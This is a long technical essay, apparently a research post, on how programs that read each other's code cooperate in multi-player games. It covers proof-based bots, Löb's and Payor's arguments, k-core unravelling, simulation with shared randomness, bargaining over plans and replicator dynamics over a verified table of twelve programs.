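If the proof system is sound, no program outside M contributes. Let T be the set of programs that contribute. Each program in T found a proof that its condition holds, so by soundness the condition does hold with T as the set of contributors. T is therefore self-supporting, and M contains it.

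If each program's condition is that the next one in a ring contributes, then everyone contributes, as in the earlier result for three DUPOCs, because each program's contribution meets the condition of the one before it.

A group in which nobody contributes would also be consistent, because the empty set is always self-supporting. When cooperation is consistent too, the programs cooperate because they act on a proof of *cooperation*, as Barasz and colleagues note for two DUPOCs. If the programs instead contributed unless they could prove that their condition fails, as CUPOD would, the theorem would apply with contributing and withholding swapped, so as many programs would withhold as could justify it to one another. If each required at least one contributor, everyone would then withhold, even in a group whose members all accept each other.

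### What the theorem assumes

The proof system must be able to confirm which programs each program accepts. This is easy if each program carries a list of those it accepts. If a program instead accepts anyone it would cooperate with in pairwise play, some lines in the compatibility graph are of no use. For example, the line between CUPOD and CooperateBot is of no use because CUPOD cooperates only when its search fails.

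The theorem also assumes unlimited proof searches. The version of Löb's theorem for limited proofs should give the same outcome once every program's limit is high enough, although Duclaux and colleagues apply it only to two-player games. In a group, the limits probably have to be higher, because each program reads all the others and a sentence about what B does has to specify every member's code. One very long program could therefore make the proofs too long for programs that do not have it on their lists.

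For groups that demand unanimity, a shorter proof exists. The forum post *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* considers three programs, which may use different proof systems. Let E be the statement "everyone cooperates". Each program cooperates if it can prove "if E is provable, then E", where "provable" means provable in all three systems. The post calls this a check that the group is trustworthy. With a single proof system, the argument, which uses a lemma by James Payor, runs as follows:

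1. If E is true, then "if E is provable, then E" is trivially true as well.
2. So if the system proves E, it also proves "if E is provable, then E".
3. The programs cooperate once they have proved that sentence. So if E is provable, E is true.
4. Step 3 has just proved the sentence that the programs were looking for. They find it, and everyone cooperates.

By the post's count, the argument takes about six lines of logic, compared with about 18 for one that first proves Löb's theorem. But this test has the same weakness as m = 2 in the group of three. If C withholds for any reason, E is false and has no proof. By Löb's theorem, the system then cannot prove "if E is provable, then E" either, so A and B withhold too.

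### Finding the contributors by repeated deletion

Nobody has to search through all possible sets to find M. The following procedure is enough:

```
remaining = all programs
repeat until nothing changes:
    delete each program whose condition fails
    when only the remaining programs contribute
```

This procedure never deletes a member of M. As long as all of M remains, each member's condition holds, because programs outside M cannot make it fail. When the deletions stop, every remaining program's condition holds. The remaining set is therefore self-supporting and cannot be larger than M, so it must be M. The order of the deletions makes no difference, and a group of n programs needs at most n deletions.

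The rounds correspond to the worlds in the tables for rings of DUPOCs. Every program contributes in world 0, the programs that survive one round contribute in world 1, and so on until the actions stop changing.

Suppose acceptance is mutual and all programs require the same number m of acceptable contributors. Then M is the largest set in which every program has lines to at least m other members. This set is the *m-core* of the compatibility graph, known in the literature as the k-core. Chitnis, Fomin and Golovach (2013), in *Preventing Unraveling in Social Networks Gets Harder*, credit the concept to Seidman.

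Bhawalkar, Kleinberg and colleagues, in *Preventing Unraveling in Social Networks*, use k-cores to model how people leave a social network. A user who stays gains 1 for each friend who also stays, minus k. Users with fewer than k friends leave. Some of their friends may then have too few and leave too, and the departures can spread to people who started with many more than k.

An example from Thomas Schelling illustrates how one incompatible pair can stop a whole group. Several people want to read, and each needs 100 watts of light. Everyone has a 60-watt lamp, and a neighbour's lamp is worth half as much as one's own. With their own lamp on, a reader gets 120 watts if two neighbours' lamps are on, but only 90 if one is. In a circle, everyone can read as long as all the lamps are on. In a line, the people at the ends cannot read, so they switch off their lamps, and then their neighbours cannot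 read either.

In this model, it can also be an equilibrium for everyone to leave. Bhawalkar and colleagues cite an earlier argument that people will settle on the largest equilibrium because it is best for everyone. The Contributor programs don't need this assumption, since Löb's theorem already selects the largest set. Users who leave a network get nothing from it, but a player who withholds in a public goods game still gets a share of the pool. So the m-core determines which programs contribute, but the players whose programs are in it may be better off outside it.

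### Five programs in a line and in a ring

With five players and the same multiplier of 1.8, each contributed unit pays 0.36 to each player. If only two players contribute, they earn 0.72 each, which is less than the 1 they started with. If three contribute, they earn 1.08 each. The safe choice is therefore m = 2, which ensures that any program that contributes has at least two others contributing alongside it.

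Suppose that A, B, C, D and E form a line in the compatibility graph, so that each accepts only its neighbours:

| Round | Programs remaining | Programs with fewer than two acceptable contributors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D, E | A and E |
| 2 | B, C, D | B and D |
| 3 | C | C |

Everyone drops out and earns 1. B, C and D each accept two others and would have contributed if those two had, but the programs at the ends of the line drop out, which makes B and D drop out, and then C.

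If A and E also accept each other, the line becomes a ring. Each program in this ring depends on both its neighbours, whereas each program in the earlier rings depended on only one other. Each has exactly two acceptable contributors, so nobody drops out and everyone earns 1.8, even though five of the ten possible pairs are incompatible. The line has six incompatible pairs, and that one extra pair lowers every player's earnings by 0.8. C loses as much as the others, although it has the same two partners in both cases.

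The number of incompatible pairs does not determine the outcome, either. Suppose that A, B and C all accept one another, C also accepts D, and D accepts E. This graph has five incompatible pairs, like the ring. But E drops out, then D does, and only A, B and C contribute. They earn 1.08 each, while D and E earn 2.08 each.

A program with many partners can still lose them all. If C accepts all four others but they reject one another, each of the four has only one acceptable contributor, so they drop out and C is left with none. *Social Resilience in Online Communities* (2013), a study of the social network Friendster, therefore looks at a user's "coreness", the largest k for which the user belongs to the k-core. When the drawbacks of staying are large relative to the benefits, only users with high coreness remain. C's coreness in the example above is only 1, even though it has four partners.

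The ring's fragility also protects it from free-riders. If any player switches to a program that withholds, the other four form a line and all drop out. The player who switched gets 1 instead of 1.8, so the ring is a program equilibrium. Five programs that all accepted one another and still required only two contributors would not be an equilibrium, because the other four would keep contributing without the free-rider, who would earn 1 + 4 × 0.36 = 2.44.

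### Stopping the unravelling

The simplest fix is for each program to count contributors regardless of who they are. In a public goods game, a unit from C is worth the same to A as a unit from B, and A contributes only after proving that the others do, so refusing to count C gives A no protection. *Evolution of commitment in the spatial Public Goods Game through institutional incentives* (2024) studies a rule of this kind, under which a joint commitment forms once enough players have committed, whoever they are. If the three programs in the original example counted everyone and required two contributors, all three would contribute, and no player could gain by withholding.

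A programmer may want to keep the list, for instance to put pressure on programs that treat third parties badly. In that case, the line of five can still cooperate if A and E lower their requirements from two to one. B then meets A's requirement, D meets E's, and the three in the middle have two neighbours each, so everyone contributes and earns 1.8. Either can safely do this alone. If only A lowers its requirement, cooperation still fails, starting at E's end, but A withholds along with everyone else and earns 1 as before.

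Bhawalkar and colleagues propose using rewards or rebates to "anchor" some members, so that they stay whatever the others do. Anchoring both ends of a line keeps all its members in. In the program game, this means replacing A and E with programs that contribute unconditionally. But contributing unconditionally carries a risk that lowering a program's requirement does not. If A's player makes this change and E's player does not, everyone except A drops out, and A earns 0.36 as the only contributor while the others earn 1.36 each.

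Programs could also count others that are willing to contribute, even if those others end up withholding. *Conditional strategies and the evolution of cooperation in spatial public goods games* (2012) uses such a rule in groups of five. Its conditional cooperators contribute if at least a certain number of the others are also conditional cooperators. In the line with m = 2, this rule stops the unravelling after one round. A and E withhold because each accepts only one other program, but B, C and D contribute and earn 1.08 each.

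However, this rule loses the guarantee that soundness provided. In the example where C accepts four programs that reject one another, C would count four compatible partners and contribute. Each of the four would count only one and withhold, leaving C with a payoff of 0.36.

In larger groups it may not be obvious which programs to anchor. For m = 2, Bhawalkar and colleagues give a fast method that always finds the best choice for a given number of anchors. For m = 3 and above, they prove that the problem is NP-hard, so no fast method works in every case unless P = NP. Even approximating the best choice is hard, because with b anchors it is NP-hard to tell groups in which a fixed share of all members can be saved from those in which at most a small multiple of b can be. Chitnis and colleagues proved that finding the best anchors remains NP-hard for compatibility graphs that can be drawn without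 crossing lines.

This hardly matters for small groups, because one can run the deletion procedure on every combination of anchors. There are only 1,140 ways to choose three anchors from 20 programs.

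## Groups that fail although every pair cooperates

If all the Contributor programs in a group accept one another, they all contribute, as long as none of them requires more contributors than there are other members. Checking the pairs is therefore enough for such a group. A general rule like this would be useful, because most known outcomes are for two programs. *Proving Your Way to Cooperation* (2026), for example, contains computer-checked proofs of how nine programs act, all in pairwise play.

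But the Contributor programs judge the others one at a time and then count. Nothing forces a program to work like that, and its behaviour towards B alone and C alone does not determine what it does when it reads both:

```
A(others):
    if B and C are both among the others:
        return D
    else:
        act like DUPOC
```

Let B and C be DUPOCs that, in a group, cooperate only if they prove that all the others do. Every pair among A, B and C cooperates. When all three play together, A's first line makes it defect, so B and C find no proof and defect too. Three DUPOCs have the same compatibility graph, but they all cooperate as a group.

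Hardly anyone would submit this A. The same failure can also happen to programs that people have good reasons to write.

### No plan that everyone accepts

Cooperating often means settling on one of several plans. Suppose that three players can carry out plan x, y or z, and that they get nothing unless they all carry out the same one:

| Plan | A gets | B gets | C gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 3 | 1 | 2 |
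| y | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| z | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Each player submits a program that lists the plans worth at least 2 to that player. The programs carry out a plan that is on everyone's list, if there is one:

```
A's list:  x, y
B's list:  y, z
C's list:  x, z
```

If two of these programs play each other for the same payoffs, they always find a plan. A and B carry out y, B and C carry out z, and A and C carry out x. Each player gets 2 or 3. But no plan is on all three lists, so the group of three gets nothing.

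The group would cooperate if one player also accepted their worst plan. If A's player added z, A would get 1, B would get 2 and C would get 3. But A's player would rather wait for another player to do this, since A gets 3 if B accepts x and 2 if C accepts y. The other two players have the same reason to wait.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies programs that negotiate in a similar way. Each program has a default action. If the defaults lead to a wasteful outcome, each program specifies a set of outcomes it would accept instead, all at least as good for every player as the default outcome. A fixed rule then picks an outcome that is in every set. If there is none, the programs use their defaults, as A, B and C would here.

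DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, players have no reason to let things get that bad. Without expecting to lose by it, each player can accept enough outcomes to guarantee everyone their own lowest payoff among the Pareto-optimal outcomes. In the example, this payoff is 1 for each player. The programs could achieve it with a lottery that cancels the deal half the time and otherwise picks x, y or z at random. A's player can safely accept this lottery because it gives B and C no more than their worst plans do, so B and C have no reason to hold out for it.

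The proof assumes that players do not expect others to punish them for accepting more outcomes. It also establishes only this minimum, and DiGiovanni and colleagues show that players do not always have a reason to go beyond it. An equal lottery over x, y and z would give everyone 2.

*Cooperative Oracles*, a forum post, guarantees a common outcome by restricting which sets of acceptable outcomes the players may name. Whatever the others do, each player must have a reply that leads to an outcome in their own set. Given some technical conditions, a fixed-point theorem then shows that the sets share an outcome. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, each player might accept any outcome in which the opponent does not earn more. The outcomes in both sets are then those with equal payoffs, and mutual cooperation is the best of these.

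A's list does not meet this condition. If B and C both insist on z, A has no reply that earns 2. To meet the condition, A would have to accept an outcome in that case too, perhaps one that earns it nothing. So the theorem guarantees a common outcome, but it may be a bad one.

### When overlapping pairs are enough

For some kinds of plan, a group can always agree if every pair can. Suppose the programs have to agree on how much each player pays into a fund, and each program accepts any amount between a lower and an upper limit. If A accepts 10 to 30, B accepts 20 to 50 and C accepts 25 to 60, all three accept anything from 25 to 30. When every pair of ranges overlaps, no program's lower limit is above another's upper limit, so every program accepts the highest of the lower limits.

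This argument does not apply to x, y and z because, however we order them on a line, one program accepts the two outer plans and rejects the middle one.

*Voting in agreeable societies* (2008) addresses the same question for voters and the political platforms they approve of. It uses a theorem about convex sets that Edouard Helly proved in 1913. A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points.

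Given a finite collection of more than d convex sets in d dimensions, if every d + 1 of them have a point in common, then all of them do.

On a line, d is 1, so it is enough to check pairs. In a plane, one has to check every three.

For lotteries over x, y and z, agreement between every pair of programs does not guarantee that the whole group agrees. The three probabilities add up to 1, so the possible lotteries form a triangle in a plane. Suppose each of three programs accepts any lottery worth at least 2 to its player on average. The three sets of accepted lotteries are convex, and all of them contain the lottery that gives x, y and z equal probability.

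If each program demands 2.1, every pair can still agree. For instance, A and B could choose y with probability 0.8 and x with probability 0.2, which gives A 2.2 and B 2.6. But the three cannot agree, because their demands add up to 6.3 and every plan is worth only 6 in total. The same is true for any demand above 2 and up to 2⅓.

Programs can avoid this by setting separate limits for each quantity, such as price and delivery date, so that the deals each program accepts form a box. A result discussed in *On (2,3)-agreeable Box Societies* (2009) implies that if every two boxes overlap, all of them share at least one deal, however many quantities there are, because the argument about lower and upper limits applies to each quantity separately. However, such programs cannot make trade-offs, such as accepting a later date only at a lower price.

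A group without a common plan might also split up. *Piercing Numbers in Approval Voting* (2017) covers results on how many plans a group needs for everyone to accept at least one. A, B and C need two. If the game allows two players to go ahead without the third, A and C could, for example, carry out x and leave B with nothing.

However, no such split is stable. C gets 2 from x but could get 3 by carrying out z with B, and B would agree. B would then do better by leaving C and carrying out y with A, and A would do better still by going back to C. Barasz and colleagues list a related open problem in which three programs that can read one another's code have to divide a prize, and lose it unless a majority agrees on how.

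### Simulations that multiply

Even programs that agree on what to do may be unable to find out that they agree. The obvious way to extend the ε-grounded FairBot to two opponents is to have it simulate both:

```
GroundedFairBot(ε)(opponent 1, opponent 2):
    with probability ε:
        return C
    otherwise:
        run both opponents
        return C if both of them return C, else D
```

Cooper and colleagues worked out how likely three of these programs are to halt, given that each run starts 2 − 2ε further runs on average. Let h be the probability that a run halts. A run halts if it cooperates outright, or if both of the runs that it starts halt:

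> h = ε + (1 − ε)h²

This equation has two solutions, 1 and ε/(1 − ε). We can tell which one is right by using h(t), the probability that a run halts with at most t levels of simulation below it.

1. With no simulations at all, h(0) = ε. This is less than ε/(1 − ε).
2. Each further level gives h(t) = ε + (1 − ε)h(t − 1)². If h(t − 1) is at most ε/(1 − ε), then so is h(t).
3. So the probability never rises above ε/(1 − ε), however many levels we allow. If ε is below one half, this is less than 1, and it is the probability of halting.

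With ε = 0.1, the successive values of h, each program's probability of halting, are 0.1, 0.109, 0.1107 and so on, approaching 0.111. The game has an outcome only if all three programs halt, which happens in about one in 729 games because they run independently. With two players, the equation is h = ε + (1 − ε)h. Its only solution is h = 1, so both programs always halt.

The group of three also halts if ε is at least one half, but larger values of ε make the programs easier to exploit. In the three-player Prisoner's Dilemma that Cooper and colleagues use, each cooperator adds 1 point to everyone's payoff and each defector keeps 2 points, so everyone gets 3 if all cooperate and 2 if all defect. Against DefectBot, the other two programs cooperate only with probability ε, so DefectBot gets 2 + 2ε on average. This is more than 3 if ε is above one half. So ε = ½ is the only value at which the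 programs are sure to halt and DefectBot gets no more than it would from mutual cooperation, but the average number of runs at that value is infinite.

In this game, it works better for each program to simulate only one of the others, chosen at random. Each run then starts less than one further run on average, so the programs halt. Cooper and colleagues show that three such programs are in equilibrium if ε is at most 1/3. If ε = 0.1 and one player switches to DefectBot, each of the others defects with probability 0.82, either because it simulates DefectBot or because it simulates the other program and that program defects. The player who switched gets 2.36 instead of 3. A ring in which each program simulates the next one also works.

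### Who defected first?

Simulating one player is enough in that game because nobody needs to know who started the trouble. Everyone responds to a defection by defecting, and this hurts the culprit along with everyone else. Cooper and colleagues also describe a game in which the programs have to punish the right player:

- Players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives all three players 3 points, or defect, which gives 8 points to the defector alone.
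- Player 1 can cooperate, which has no effect on the payoffs, or punish player 2 or player 3. This takes 3 points from the punished player and gives them to the other one.

These are some of the outcomes:

| Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Payoffs to 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | 6, 6, 6 |
| Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates | 3, 11, 3 |
| Punishes 2 | Defects | Cooperates | 3, 8, 6 |
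| Cooperates | Defects | Defects | 0, 8, 8 |
| Punishes 2 | Defects | Defects | 0, 5, 11 |
| Punishes 3 | Defects | Defects | 0, 11, 5 |

Player 2 gains 5 points by defecting alone. Players 1 and 3 can each take away 3 points by defecting in return, so player 2 ends up worse off than before only if both do. If player 1 punishes player 3 by mistake, player 2 gets 11 points.

Suppose player 1's program simulates one of the other two players at random, while the programs of players 2 and 3 simulate each other. If player 2 switches to DefectBot, player 3's program detects this and defects too. Player 1's program then finds a defection whichever player it simulates, and it cannot determine whether that player defected first or in response. If it punishes the player it simulated, it punishes each of them half the time. The punishments cancel out, and player 2 gets about 8 on average.

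Simulating one player more often than the other does not solve the problem. According to Cooper and colleagues, player 1 can deter player 2 only if its probability of simulating player 2 exceeds its probability of simulating player 3 by at least 2/3. Deterring player 3 requires the opposite. They show that the same conflict arises if player 1 always punishes the player it did not simulate.

This difficulty does not arise with two players, because a program that sees its opponent defect has nobody else to blame.

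### Simulation with shared randomness

Cooper and colleagues solve both problems, the multiplying simulations and the unclear blame, with what they call correlated grounded programs. All the programs read the same random sequence of numbers between 0 and 1. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one that is below ε. This count, T, is the number of earlier rounds in an imaginary repeated game:

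```
CorrelatedBot(ε)(others, sequence):
    T = how many numbers come before the first one below ε
    for each round from 1 to T:
        run every program, including myself, in that round
    return my move, given what everyone did in those rounds
```

To put the others in an earlier round, the program removes numbers from the start of the sequence before passing it on. Suppose ε is 0.1 and the sequence begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.04, so T is 2. For round 1, the program runs every program on the sequence starting at 0.04, where they make their opening moves, and for round 2, on the sequence starting at 0.35. T is smaller in every simulation than in the run that started it, so the process must end. A program cannot detect whether it is inside a simulation, because it does not receive the numbers that its caller removed.

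In the game with punishments, players 2 and 3 can now submit programs that cooperate until someone defects and defect from then on. Player 1's program cooperates until someone defects and then punishes whoever defected first. If player 2 switches to DefectBot, player 2 defects in round 1 while player 3 still cooperates, so player 1's program can identify player 2 as the first defector. Player 2 gets 11 if T is 0, which happens with probability ε, and 5 otherwise. Player 2's expected payoff is 5 + 6ε, which is no more than 6 if ε is at most 1/6.

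(This only deters players from switching on their own. Players 2 and 3 would get 8 each on average by both switching to DefectBot.)

Cooper and colleagues prove that the method works for any number of players. With a small enough ε, these programs can support any payoffs the players could reach together, provided each player gets more than the others could limit them to.

The programs halt even if their programmers choose different values of ε. The program with the smallest ε always has the highest count, and this count falls with every simulation until it reaches zero. If all the programs start by cooperating and continue until they see a defection, they also cooperate, because no simulated round contains a defection. But the theorem about equilibria requires a common ε, so it does not guarantee that nobody gains by switching when the values differ.

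The method is slow unless the programs store their results. With ε = 0.1, T is 9 on average. In a group of three, a program with T = 9 starts 262,143 simulations, including nested ones, but only 27 are distinct. If the programs run each of these once and reuse the result, the average running time is at most polynomial in 1/ε. Otherwise, it is infinite for small ε.

The players also need a source of shared randomness. Cooper and colleagues suggest that each player include a random string of bits in their program. The programs combine the strings and generate the sequence from the result. No player can influence the result as long as at least one other player chose their string at random.

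One weakness is that a finite string limits how high T can be. A program that reaches the highest possible T cannot be in a simulation, so it can safely defect. Cooper and colleagues hope this is too hard to exploit when the strings are long, but leave the question for future work.

### Simulation without shared randomness

If each program has only its own random sequence, the same design still halts, and for small ε it still makes cooperation an equilibrium in the game with punishments. Each player's payoff in that game is a sum of separate amounts, one for each player's action, so two punishments have the same total effect on average whether or not they happen together.

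In another of Cooper and colleagues' examples, punishment works only if two players punish at the same time. Three pirates have 30 gold pieces to share. If they all cooperate, each gets 10. If one defects and the others cooperate, the defector takes 14 and the others get nothing. Pirates can also hire a lawyer. A single lawyer does not stop a defector, but if two pirates each hire one, all three get 9 whatever the third does.

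With shared randomness, pirates 2 and 3 can both hire a lawyer whenever pirate 1 defects, unless T is 0, which is unlikely. When they do, pirate 1 gets 9 instead of 10, and so has no reason to defect.

If the two opponents use separate random sequences, pirate 1 can profit by defecting three quarters of the time. Its program makes this choice using a number so far along the random sequence that it is the same in every simulation one opponent runs. In each opponent's simulations, pirate 1 therefore either always defects or always cooperates, and the probability that it defects is at most 3/4. Because their sequences are separate, the two opponents often reach different conclusions about pirate 1.

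Suppose each opponent hires a lawyer when it sees pirate 1 defect. The probability that both do is at most 9/16, so when pirate 1 really defects, the defection succeeds at least 7/16 of the time. Pirate 1 then gets at least 10.75 on average. If the opponents respond by defecting instead, pirate 1 gets at least 10.66. Both are more than the 10 it gets from cooperating.

Cooper and colleagues prove that, without shared randomness, full cooperation in the pirates' game cannot be an equilibrium among programs that learn about each other only by running each other. The proof excludes programs that punish others by refusing to halt. It is not known exactly which outcomes simulation-based programs can support without shared randomness.

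### One statement for the whole group

Programs that search for proofs avoid the problem of multiplying simulations, because one proof can cover the whole group. In the test based on Payor's lemma, E is the statement "everyone cooperates", and each program cooperates if it can prove "if E is provable, then E".

The programs may use different proof systems, but each system must include Peano Arithmetic. Every programmer also needs to know which systems the others use, because "provable" means provable in all of them. "Everyone" must refer to the same group in every program, and "cooperates" to the same actions. Demski (2025) points out in *Comparing Payor & Löb* that the test needs a definition of cooperation in advance. The test therefore cannot help A, B and C choose between x, y and z.

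Trying one plan after another can also fail. Suppose A looks for a proof that everyone carries out x and, if it finds none, for a proof that everyone carries out y. B looks for the same two proofs but starts with y. In world 0, where every search succeeds, A carries out x and B carries out y. Neither "everyone carries out x" nor "everyone carries out y" is true in that world, so neither is provable, and the programs carry out neither plan.

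The players could avoid this by comparing their lists first and using a shared rule to choose a plan. They have to pick the same rule, but DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that they need not bargain over it, because they can get the same outcomes under any rule by changing which outcomes they accept.

The test based on Payor's lemma is no more tolerant than DUPOC's. *Is there only one FairBot?*, a 2026 forum post, finds that the two conditions are equivalent in the two-player case. Demski warns that cooperation based on Löb's theorem is fragile, because a small difference in the strength of the proof systems can decide whether it works. Demski expects Payor's lemma to be easier to adapt to programs that reason with probabilities, but had not yet found a way to do it.

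In the game with punishments, proving E is enough for everyone to cooperate, but if E is false, player 1 still has to work out whom to punish. Player 1's program could punish whichever player provably defects. This works if player 2 switches to DefectBot. Player 3's program also defects, but only because its search for a proof failed, and Peano Arithmetic cannot prove that the search failed. So player 1 punishes player 2, who gets 5.

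Player 2 could instead submit a program that defects unless it finds a proof that 0 = 1. In practice this program always defects, but its defection also depends on a failed proof search, so Peano Arithmetic cannot prove that it defects. Player 1's program therefore punishes nobody, and player 2 gets 8 instead of 6.

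## How common the failure is among known programs, and whether selection removes it

Most of the open triples so far come from programs chosen to produce them. To estimate how often such triples arise otherwise, we need a set of programs for which we know the outcome of every pairing. Duclaux and colleagues tabulate how twelve programs act against one another and against their own copies.

### How the table was produced

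Twelve programs form 78 pairings, 66 between different programs and 12 between a program and its own copy. For each pairing, Duclaux and colleagues proved a theorem about what the two programs do when both have the same proof-search budget. Some of these theorems hold for every budget and the rest for every sufficiently large one. The researchers did not run the programs, because trying every proof within a useful budget would take far too long.

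The proofs are written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the 159,000 lines in about two months. The arguments from Löb's theorem rely on a bound on how long a proof must be to confirm that another proof exists, and about 96,000 of the lines establish that bound.

The outcomes of nine of the 78 pairings depend on the unsolved question of how long a proof must be to show that a search fails. Each of these pairings includes DUPOC or CIMCIC. Duclaux and colleagues assume by default that such proofs do not fit within the budget. Under this assumption, DUPOC or CIMCIC defects and the other program cooperates. The counts below use this default unless otherwise noted.

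### Counting the open triples

Duclaux and colleagues do not count open triples, so the counts here are new. Three programs that all cooperate with one another count as three connected triples, one for each choice of the middle program.

The paper's main set has eight programs: CooperateBot, DefectBot, TitForTatBot, OBot, DUPOC, CUPOD, DBot and EBot. DBot does the opposite of what its opponent would do to DefectBot. EBot defects against any program that cooperates with DefectBot and runs further tests on the rest.

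Of the 28 pairs of programs, 8 cooperate. These pairs form 16 connected triples, in which a middle program cooperates with the programs at both ends. Ten of the triples are open, meaning that the two end programs don't cooperate with each other. In 8 of the open triples, one end program exploits the other, and in the remaining 2, both end programs defect. Those 2 triples have CooperateBot in the middle and OBot at one end, with DUPOC at the other end in one triple and CUPOD in the other.

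When two of these programs share a partner, they cooperate with each other in 6 of 16 cases (38%), compared with 29% among all pairs. A shared partner is therefore only weak evidence that two programs are compatible.

The full set adds CupodTrollBot, DupocTrollBot, CIMCIC and DIMDID. DIMDID defects if it can prove that its own defection implies its opponent's. In this set, 25 of 66 pairs cooperate, and they form 110 connected triples, in which two programs each cooperate with a third. Of these triples, 50 are open, meaning that the two programs don't cooperate with each other, and in 17 of those both defect. Two programs with a common partner cooperate in 55% of cases, compared with 38% of all pairs.

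The next table shows how many of the other eleven programs each one cooperates with, how often it is in the middle of an open triple, and what it would earn by playing each of the others once, with the payoffs used throughout:

| Program | Partners | Open triples with it in the middle | Cooperates with its own copy | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 8 | 15 | yes | 24 |
| TitForTatBot | 7 | 10 | yes | 30 |
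| DIMDID | 6 | 9 | no | 21 |
| DupocTrollBot | 6 | 5 | yes | 19 |
| CUPOD | 5 | 7 | no | 19 |
| CupodTrollBot | 5 | 2 | yes | 16 |
| DUPOC | 3 | 0 | yes | 32 |
| CIMCIC | 3 | 0 | yes | 35 |
| OBot | 3 | 0 | no | 26 |
| DBot | 2 | 1 | no | 18 |
| EBot | 2 | 1 | yes | 23 |
| DefectBot | 0 | 0 | no | 23 |

CooperateBot and TitForTatBot are in the middle of half the open triples because they have many partners, which often reject one another. CIMCIC and DUPOC have the two highest totals, despite having only three partners each, because they exploit several programs whose cooperation they cannot verify. Most of this advantage depends on the default assumption, since five of the six programs that CIMCIC exploits are in the unsettled pairings.

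### The largest compatible group

The largest group in which every pair cooperates has five members: CooperateBot, TitForTatBot, CupodTrollBot, DupocTrollBot and DIMDID. It is the only such group of five. Among the eight programs of the main set, the two largest such groups have three members each: CooperateBot, TitForTatBot and either DUPOC or CUPOD.

The group of five is compatible partly because some of its members require little of an opponent before cooperating, which also makes the group easy to exploit. CooperateBot and the two trolls all cooperate with DefectBot. If DefectBot joins the group and everyone plays everyone else once, it gets 4 from each of those three and 1 from each of the other two, for a total of 14, while the original members get 12 or 13.

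### The counts depend on who chose the programs

Duclaux and colleagues chose some of these programs from earlier papers and the 2013 tournament on LessWrong, and added others of their own. The programs are not a sample of those that people or AI systems would submit, so the share of open triples among them does not estimate how common the failure would be in practice.

The counts are also very sensitive to the choice. To check their other results, Duclaux and colleagues repeated the analysis with four sets of programs, each containing the one before. Counting the open triples in each set gives:

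| Set | Pairs that cooperate | Connected triples | Open triples | Open triples with mutual defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven programs (without CUPOD) | 4 of 21 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Eight programs | 8 of 28 | 16 | 10 | 2 |
| Ten programs (with the trolls) | 16 of 45 | 55 | 22 | 8 |
| Twelve programs | 25 of 66 | 110 | 50 | 17 |

Removing CUPOD from the eight programs reduces the number of open triples from 10 to 2.

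If the unsettled proofs do fit within the budget, contrary to the default assumption, DUPOC also cooperates with DBot and EBot. This raises the number of cooperating pairs among the eight programs from 8 to 10. It also raises the number of open triples from 10 to 17, out of 23 connected triples, because DBot and EBot do not cooperate with DUPOC's other partners or with each other. Making more pairs cooperate can therefore make cooperation less transitive.

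The programs submitted to the 2013 tournament behaved differently from this collection. According to *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results*, the three highest-scoring entries ignored their opponent's code and acted at random. A commenter reran the tournament 100 times to average out luck. In the reruns, the best program cooperated with the three CooperateBots and defected against every other program. The second-place program had defected in every match of the original tournament. Its programmer had meant it to cooperate with opponents that properly simulated it, and had expected many more such opponents.

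### What selection does to an open triple

If programs that earn more become more common, incompatible programs might disappear by themselves. Duclaux and colleagues tested this with replicator dynamics, a standard model from evolutionary game theory. Programs meet at random in pairs, and their shares of the population change according to the rule

> growth rate of a program's share = its average payoff − the average payoff in the population.

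A small example shows what this rule does to a strict open triple. Suppose that A, B and C each cooperate with their own copies, that B cooperates with both A and C, and that A and C defect against each other. If A makes up 40% of the population and B and C 30% each, their average payoffs are:

- A: 0.4 × 3 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.3 × 1 = 2.4
- B: 3
- C: 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.3 × 3 = 2.2

C does worst, because it meets A more often than A meets C. As C becomes rarer, A has fewer bad encounters but C does not, so C dies out. A and B survive and always cooperate. Selection therefore removes the open triple by eliminating whichever of A and C was less common at the start, not by making either more tolerant.

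### The selection experiment

Duclaux and colleagues started from 1,000 random mixtures of the eight programs. All 1,000 populations reached full cooperation, although a population consisting only of DefectBots would also have been an equilibrium. These programs were left at the end:

| Surviving programs | Populations |
|---|---|
| CooperateBot, DUPOC and TitForTatBot | 955 |
| DUPOC and TitForTatBot | 30 |
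| DUPOC alone | 8 |
| CooperateBot and DUPOC | 7 |

DUPOC survived every time, with a final share between 15% and 100%. Without it, DefectBot or OBot could spread in a population of the other two surviving programs, CooperateBot and TitForTatBot. DefectBot gets 4 from CooperateBot and 1 from the other two, so it averages more than the surviving programs' 3, and spreads, if CooperateBot's share is above two thirds. OBot earns 1 point more than a surviving program when it meets TitForTatBot and 2 points less when it meets DUPOC, so it spreads if there are more than twice as many TitForTatBots as DUPOCs. For neither to spread, at least one ninth of the population must be DUPOC, the minimum that Duclaux and colleagues found for every fully cooperative equilibrium.

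CUPOD is just as compatible with CooperateBot and TitForTatBot, but it never survived. Two CUPODs defect against each other, and in this model a program often meets its own copies once it becomes common. DUPOC also exploits CUPOD.

Adding the two trolls lowered the share of populations that reached full cooperation to 97.5%. DupocTrollBot cooperates with DefectBot but defects against DUPOC, so it helps DefectBot and hurts DUPOC. In some populations DUPOC became extremely rare, and almost all the other programs were DefectBots or OBots. DUPOC then does better than the others only when it meets another DUPOC. Its growth rate is about twice its share of the population, so it takes about 1/(2x) units of time to become common again from a share of x, or about 500 million units from a share of one in a billion. The longest simulations ran for a billion units, and 23 populations were still defecting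 at the end.

In the model, a program's share of the population can become tiny but never reach zero. A real population is finite, so it could lose DUPOC altogether. Defection would then be permanent unless someone submitted DUPOC or a similar program again.

With CIMCIC and DIMDID also added, all 1,000 populations reached full cooperation again. CIMCIC acts like DUPOC towards each of the eight original programs, but DupocTrollBot does not single it out. The set with the most open triples did better than the set of ten, which has fewer than half as many, so the number of open triples at the start does not predict whether selection leads to cooperation.

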